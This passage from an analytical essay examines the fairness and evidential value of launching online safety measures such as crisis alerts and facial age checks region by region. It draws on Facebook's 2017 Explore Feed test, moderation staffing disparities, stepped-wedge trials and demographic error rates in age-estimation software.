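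Even when these checks go well, the claim that harm will fall depends on results from other places. The claim is strongest if the company has run sound experiments in many different regions, including some that resemble the new one in language, schooling and services, and found similar effects in all of them. Choosing those regions at random from all the places where the company plans to launch would protect against site selection bias. If the company can't do that, it can at least test its prediction method on regions where it has already measured the effect. With ten such regions, it would predict the effect in each from the other nine and measure the errors. If the predicted reduction in Greece were 20%, errors of 2 or 3 percentage points would be reassuring, but errors of 15 points would not.

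This check would still miss anything the ten regions have in common. If all ten use English, the predictions could be very accurate without showing how well the safeguard works in Greek.

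## Who gets the safeguard first and who waits

While a company tests its crisis classifier in Greek, teenagers in Greece go without crisis alerts. They could reasonably complain that the company is denying them protection that teenagers elsewhere already have. People in regions where the classifier has launched can complain instead that the company is testing something unproven on them. Which complaint is stronger depends on how much anyone knows about the safeguard's benefit and on how much it burdens the people it covers.

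A notice with a helpline number hardly inconveniences users. If sound experiments have shown that it helps, the regions still waiting for it are losing out, and the regions that have it have little to object to. An age check is a much greater burden because every user has to submit to a face scan or show a document, and some lose access by mistake. If nobody knows yet whether the check reduces harm, users in the first region are certain to bear that burden but may not benefit, so those in the waiting region may be better off.

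Both complaints can be right, because a safeguard often helps some people and burdens others. An age check for chat may protect a child from strangers while cutting off an adult who has no identity document.

Companies sometimes want to give inconsistent answers to the countries that get a safeguard first and the countries that wait. A company that tells regulators the safeguard works needs a good reason to make other countries wait for it. If the company says it is staging the launch to find out whether the safeguard works, it is experimenting on the first countries and owes them some of what researchers owe their subjects.

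### Facebook's Explore Feed test

People in six countries had good grounds for the second complaint in 2017, when Facebook tested a new design on them. The design was an ordinary product change, not a safeguard, but the test shows what a launch region can lose. From 19 October, the main feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka showed only friends' posts and paid content. Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017) describes how posts from news outlets, charities and political parties moved to a separate Explore Feed, which users had to open with a button. Organisations could pay to return to the main feed.

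Many of these organisations depended on Facebook. The Guatemalan news site Nómada got 46% of its 1.5 million visits in the previous quarter from Facebook. A Serbian investigative newsroom got more than half of its page views there, and its editor complained in a New York Times article that Serbia had become "an unwilling laboratory" (Dojcinovic 2017, *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg*). In Cambodia, the test began about six weeks after the independent Cambodia Daily closed under government pressure, and four weeks before the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party.

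*Facebook News Feed Changes* (Settles, 2018), a guide for independent publishers, cites some publishers who reported that engagement with their Facebook posts fell by 60–80%. The Slovak newspaper Denník N lost nearly half of its impressions (the number of times its posts appeared on someone's screen). But visits to its website fell by only 3% in November and 6% in December, probably because most of its readers didn't come through Facebook.

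Settles also compared publishers in the test countries with similar ones nearby. Facebook's share of traffic fell more than twice as much for the test-country publishers. Their total visits were over 10% lower in 2017 than in 2016, while visits mostly rose elsewhere. The comparison of total visits is weak evidence, because the test covered only the final ten weeks or so of 2017. If visits are spread evenly over the year, a site that lost all its visitors from 19 October onward would have ended the year down by about a fifth. Publishers in one test country seem to have lost 40%, so something else must also have reduced their traffic.

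Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) wrote for the company that people had been less satisfied with the posts they saw, and that having two feeds had not helped them connect with friends and family. He acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to reach and that Facebook had explained it badly. The company promised to change how it decides where to test new products, but it offered the publishers nothing for their losses.

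By then, Facebook had begun a milder change worldwide, which it expected to reduce news from about 5% of the feed to 4%. Users in the six test countries had lost almost all unpaid posts of this kind from their feeds. Their answers helped Facebook avoid releasing a bad product everywhere else, but it could have asked the same questions of a random 1% of users in many countries. News outlets in each country would have lost at most a small part of their audience. That test would have revealed less about how publishers adapt when a whole country changes, but nothing in Facebook's announcement suggests that it was trying to learn this.

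### The same places waiting each time

The first complaint grows stronger when the same regions wait for one safeguard after another. In October 2021, The New York Times reported on internal Facebook documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The company had allotted the United States 87% of its budget for time spent on classifying misinformation, although North America had about 10% of its daily users. On these figures, Facebook budgeted roughly 60 times as much per user in the United States as in the rest of the world. The company replied that the figures were incomplete and left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

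Staffing by language was just as uneven at X. In its first transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, in 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators who worked in English, 81 in German, and one each in Dutch and Polish, which is too few to review posts in either language day and night. These numbers don't measure how much harm each group of users suffered, because far more posts are in English and software does much of the moderation.

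Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015, when hatred of the Rohingya minority was already spreading on the site in Myanmar. With so few reviewers, the company had little chance of anticipating the later violence, though more reviewers might not have prevented it.

Low investment in a region also makes its need for more harder to see. When a region has few reviewers and a poor classifier, the company detects few harmful conversations there. The region then looks safe in the company's counts, and the company may rank it low in the queue for the next safeguard.

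### When a lottery is fair

Researchers who run stepped-wedge trials often defend the random order as fair. If every region will get the safeguard but the company can't launch it everywhere at once, a lottery gives each region the same chance of going first. It also prevents powerful regions from pushing ahead.

In the 1980s, it was impractical for The Gambia to supply a hepatitis B vaccine to the whole country at once, so it introduced the vaccine area by area, in random order, over about four years. Doctors already knew that the vaccine prevented infection, but not how many cases of liver cancer it would prevent decades later. The phased introduction let researchers study that question without making people wait longer than supply limits required.

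Some critics of stepped-wedge trials argue that researchers shouldn't withhold a treatment they know works, or promise everyone a treatment they don't know works. The Gambian case is a partial answer, since people can know that something helps in one way and still be unsure about a larger benefit. A company might know that its crisis alerts reach parents within an hour without knowing whether they reduce self-harm. The objection is stronger when the safeguard is burdensome. If a company commits to face scans in every region before it knows whether they work, the later regions may get them even if the early results are bad.

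Mexico's Progresa is a harder case for the fairness argument. From 1997, the programme paid poor rural families if their children attended school and the family visited a clinic. To evaluate it, researchers randomly chose 320 of 506 villages where families would begin receiving money in the spring of 1998. Families in the other 186 waited until the end of 1999. Some delay was unavoidable because the government couldn't have enrolled every poor village at once.

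But the programme grew from about 300,000 families in 1997 to about 2.6 million by the end of 1999, so it enrolled many villages outside the study while those 186 waited. A shortage explains why some villages had to wait, but not why these waited longer than so many others, and at least part of their wait served the evaluation. The results helped the programme survive a change of government and encouraged other countries to copy it. But the families who waited had not agreed to do so for the sake of the research, and they were among the poorest in Mexico.

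A company that uses a lottery should be able to show that the shortage is real, that the regions in the draw have similar claims, and that none of them waits longer than the shortage requires. If it extends the wait to get better evidence, it should say so and justify the extra wait separately.

### Real shortages and chosen ones

Unlike vaccines, which can run out, software can be copied at almost no cost. If a safeguard works in Portugal and the company has simply not switched it on in Brazil, the company is choosing to delay it there.

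The usual reason given for making some regions wait is a shortage of supporting work, such as translation, human review, local crisis services and legal checks. Some of these shortages are real, but a large AI company can afford to fix them. Suppose it wants one reviewer on duty at all hours in each language. A week has 168 hours, so allowing for holidays and sickness it needs five or six people per language. At $70,000 a year each, reviewers for twenty languages would cost roughly $8 million a year. Hiring and training them might take several months, which could justify a short delay.

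Crisis services are harder to expand. A company can help fund a national helpline but can't create a good one in a few weeks. Directing a suicidal teenager to a number that nobody answers could make matters worse.

Legal differences can also require changes to a product. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography, while the EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to determine users' ages. German law also requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is feasible and reasonable. An age check that requires a verified account could therefore satisfy the British rule but conflict with the German one.

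A company's claim that it lacks the staff to extend a safeguard to a region is less convincing if it already sells the product there. If it has found people to translate, market and support a chatbot in Greek, it has shown that it can work in Greek. It could also have held back the riskiest features in Greece until the safeguard was ready, so that both arrived together.

### Unequal errors within a launched region

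People in a launched region don't all get the same protection. The clearest evidence comes from facial age estimation, because testers can use photographs of people whose ages they know. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by NIST, the American standards agency. The tests covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. One test uses a rule called Challenge 25, which admits anyone who looks 25 or older and asks everyone else for further proof of age. The wide margin should stop nearly all 17-year-olds.

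On photographs from immigration offices, girls aged 14 to 17 got through more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms. The gaps could be large even for a leading company. These are the shares of 17-year-olds who got through with the latest algorithm in the tests from Yoti, a British supplier of age checks:

| Region of birth | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% |
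| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% |

The figure for East African girls has a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the gap between girls and boys is much clearer than the gaps between regions. The photographs were not selfies taken at home, where poor light and odd angles probably cause more errors. A girl who passes as an adult loses whatever protection the service gives to minors.

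NIST used region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and did not measure skin tone. The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial did, and its *Part D* reports more false positives among users with darker skin. According to the trial's summary, suppliers also had too few images of Indigenous Australians. In Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025), the average error for girls aged 6 to 12 was 1.1 years for the lightest of three skin tones and 1.5 for the darkest. Yoti says that, with suitable thresholds, its software correctly classifies nearly the same share of each group. That share is the right thing to measure, because an error matters only if it puts someone on the wrong side of the threshold, but a company has to check it at the threshold it actually uses.

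Averages can hide even larger errors. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested a model whose overall bias on one set of photographs was only −0.08 years, because it overestimated the youngest people by 3.3 years and underestimated the oldest by 4.8, and the two errors cancelled out. Estimates skewed towards middle age make children look older, which is the dangerous error for a child-safety check.

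Errors are most common among people close to the age limit. The Australian trial measured how often software let people of each age through a gate meant for those aged 16 and over. It admitted 38% of 13-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 73% of 15-year-olds, and refused 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds. The trial's text gives lower refusal rates for 16- and 17-year-olds, 8.5% and 2.6%, without explanation. These figures exclude two suppliers whose software did consistently badly.

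A company can admit fewer children by requiring people to look several years older than the age limit, but it will then turn away more young adults. With Yoti's latest algorithm in the NIST tests, raising the required apparent age from 22 to 28 cut the weighted share of minors who got through from 4.8% to 0.4%. The share of adults stopped rose from 5.3% to 15.2%, and most of them would have been in their late teens and twenties. Being stopped is a nuisance for adults with a passport, but those without documents could lose access altogether.

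Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between groups had narrowed among the newest algorithms in the May 2026 round. One new entry wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. If software tends to estimate higher ages for women, that would explain both this gap and the earlier one, since fewer women would face further checks and more girls would get through.

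POST, the British Parliament's science research office, cites a 2026 government study that found the main obstacle to fairer software was a lack of representative, high-quality data, and that the market was unlikely to fix this alone. The order in which regions get a launch could make the problem worse. If a company improves its software with what it learns in the first regions, people who look or behave like those in the waiting regions will continue to get the worst results.

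### Four ways to order a launch

Suppose a company has eight equally large regions ready for a safeguard that prevents 20% of harmful episodes. Four regions each have 200 episodes a month, and the other four each have 100. The company can launch in two regions at the start of each quarter, so every region has the safeguard after nine months. The launch order affects how many episodes the safeguard prevents in those nine months.

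Launching in the worst-affected regions first prevents 1,320 episodes. Choosing the first regions by lottery from all eight prevents 1,080 on average, but only 840 if the four safer regions are drawn first. Choosing them for commercial convenience could prevent anywhere from 840 to 1,320, depending on whether the easiest markets are also the worst affected.

The company can also combine need with chance. It puts the four worst-affected regions in the first two waves and draws lots to decide which two of them start, then does the same with the other four. This prevents 1,320 episodes, the same number as ordering the regions strictly by need, because the regions within each group are equally affected.

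| Rule | Fairness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial convenience | Favours rich markets and widely spoken languages | Poor, because the reasons for going first may also affect harm |
| Greatest need | Helps the worst affected first, if the company measures need properly | Poor, because launched regions start with more harm and may improve anyway |
| Lottery among all regions | Equal chances, but a region in crisis may come last | Strongest, with 2,520 possible orders of launch here |
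| Lottery among regions of similar need | Puts need first and gives equal claims equal chances | Good, but with fewer possible draws and fewer useful comparisons |

Using the last rule means losing some evidence. Each group of four has six possible draws, making 36 combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.028. Each fair comparison also covers only two launched and two waiting regions for three months, which is too little data to detect a change in a rare harm. The rule is still probably the best of the four when needs clearly differ, though it becomes an ordinary lottery when they don't.

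Both rules based on need require a good measure of it, and the company's own reports would favour regions where its detection is already good. Surveys and hospital records are better, although poorer countries may have neither. A company could put regions with missing data in the high-need group until it knows more, because a lack of information is often a sign of neglect.

A lottery can't correct an unfair choice of which regions enter it. If the company prepares the safeguard only in English, a fair draw among English-speaking regions doesn't help the other regions.

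### Consent, oversight and a promised date

Individual consent is hard to get when a safeguard covers a whole region. A user can't easily opt out of a law, and an age check that children could decline would be useless. General public support is a poor substitute for consent. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. In a large Australian survey, only about 38% of adults felt comfortable sharing a face scan or voice recording to prove their age.

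A company can still tell people what it is testing, for how long, and what happens to their data. It can also offer more than one way to pass an age check, so that people who dislike face scans or have no ID aren't shut out. Researchers who want to interview users or link the results to health records should ask for consent in the usual way.

Where individuals can't refuse, someone independent should be able to object for them. A regulator or a local ethics committee could do this in many countries. In Cambodia in 2017, the government would have been a bad choice to protect independent newspapers, so local journalists and charities would have needed a say too. Facebook could have identified most of the likely losses by asking a few publishers in each country how much of their traffic came from its feed.

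The overseers also need the power to stop a launch, under rules that the company sets in advance. For an age check, the company might agree to pause if more than 2% of adults in any large group lose access for over a week, or if independent tests show that the check misses twice as many girls as boys. The rules should also require the company to launch in the remaining regions as soon as it can if the early regions show a clear benefit, even if this ends the comparison early. Both decisions would need the thresholds corrected for repeated looks at the data.

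Companies should give waiting regions a launch date for a safeguard rather than promising it "soon," as OpenAI did with age prediction in Europe. A better promise would state the launch deadline for each country, the remaining work and the temporary protection people will have until then. If the company misses a deadline, it should publish the reason and a new date.

A fixed date for giving waiting regions the safeguard may end the comparison before harm has had time to change. For a cheap safeguard that very probably helps, the company should keep the date and accept weaker evidence. For face scans with an unknown benefit, a longer comparison is easier to defend, provided the company promises from the start that waiting regions will get the scans by the stated date unless results from the first regions trigger the stopping rules.
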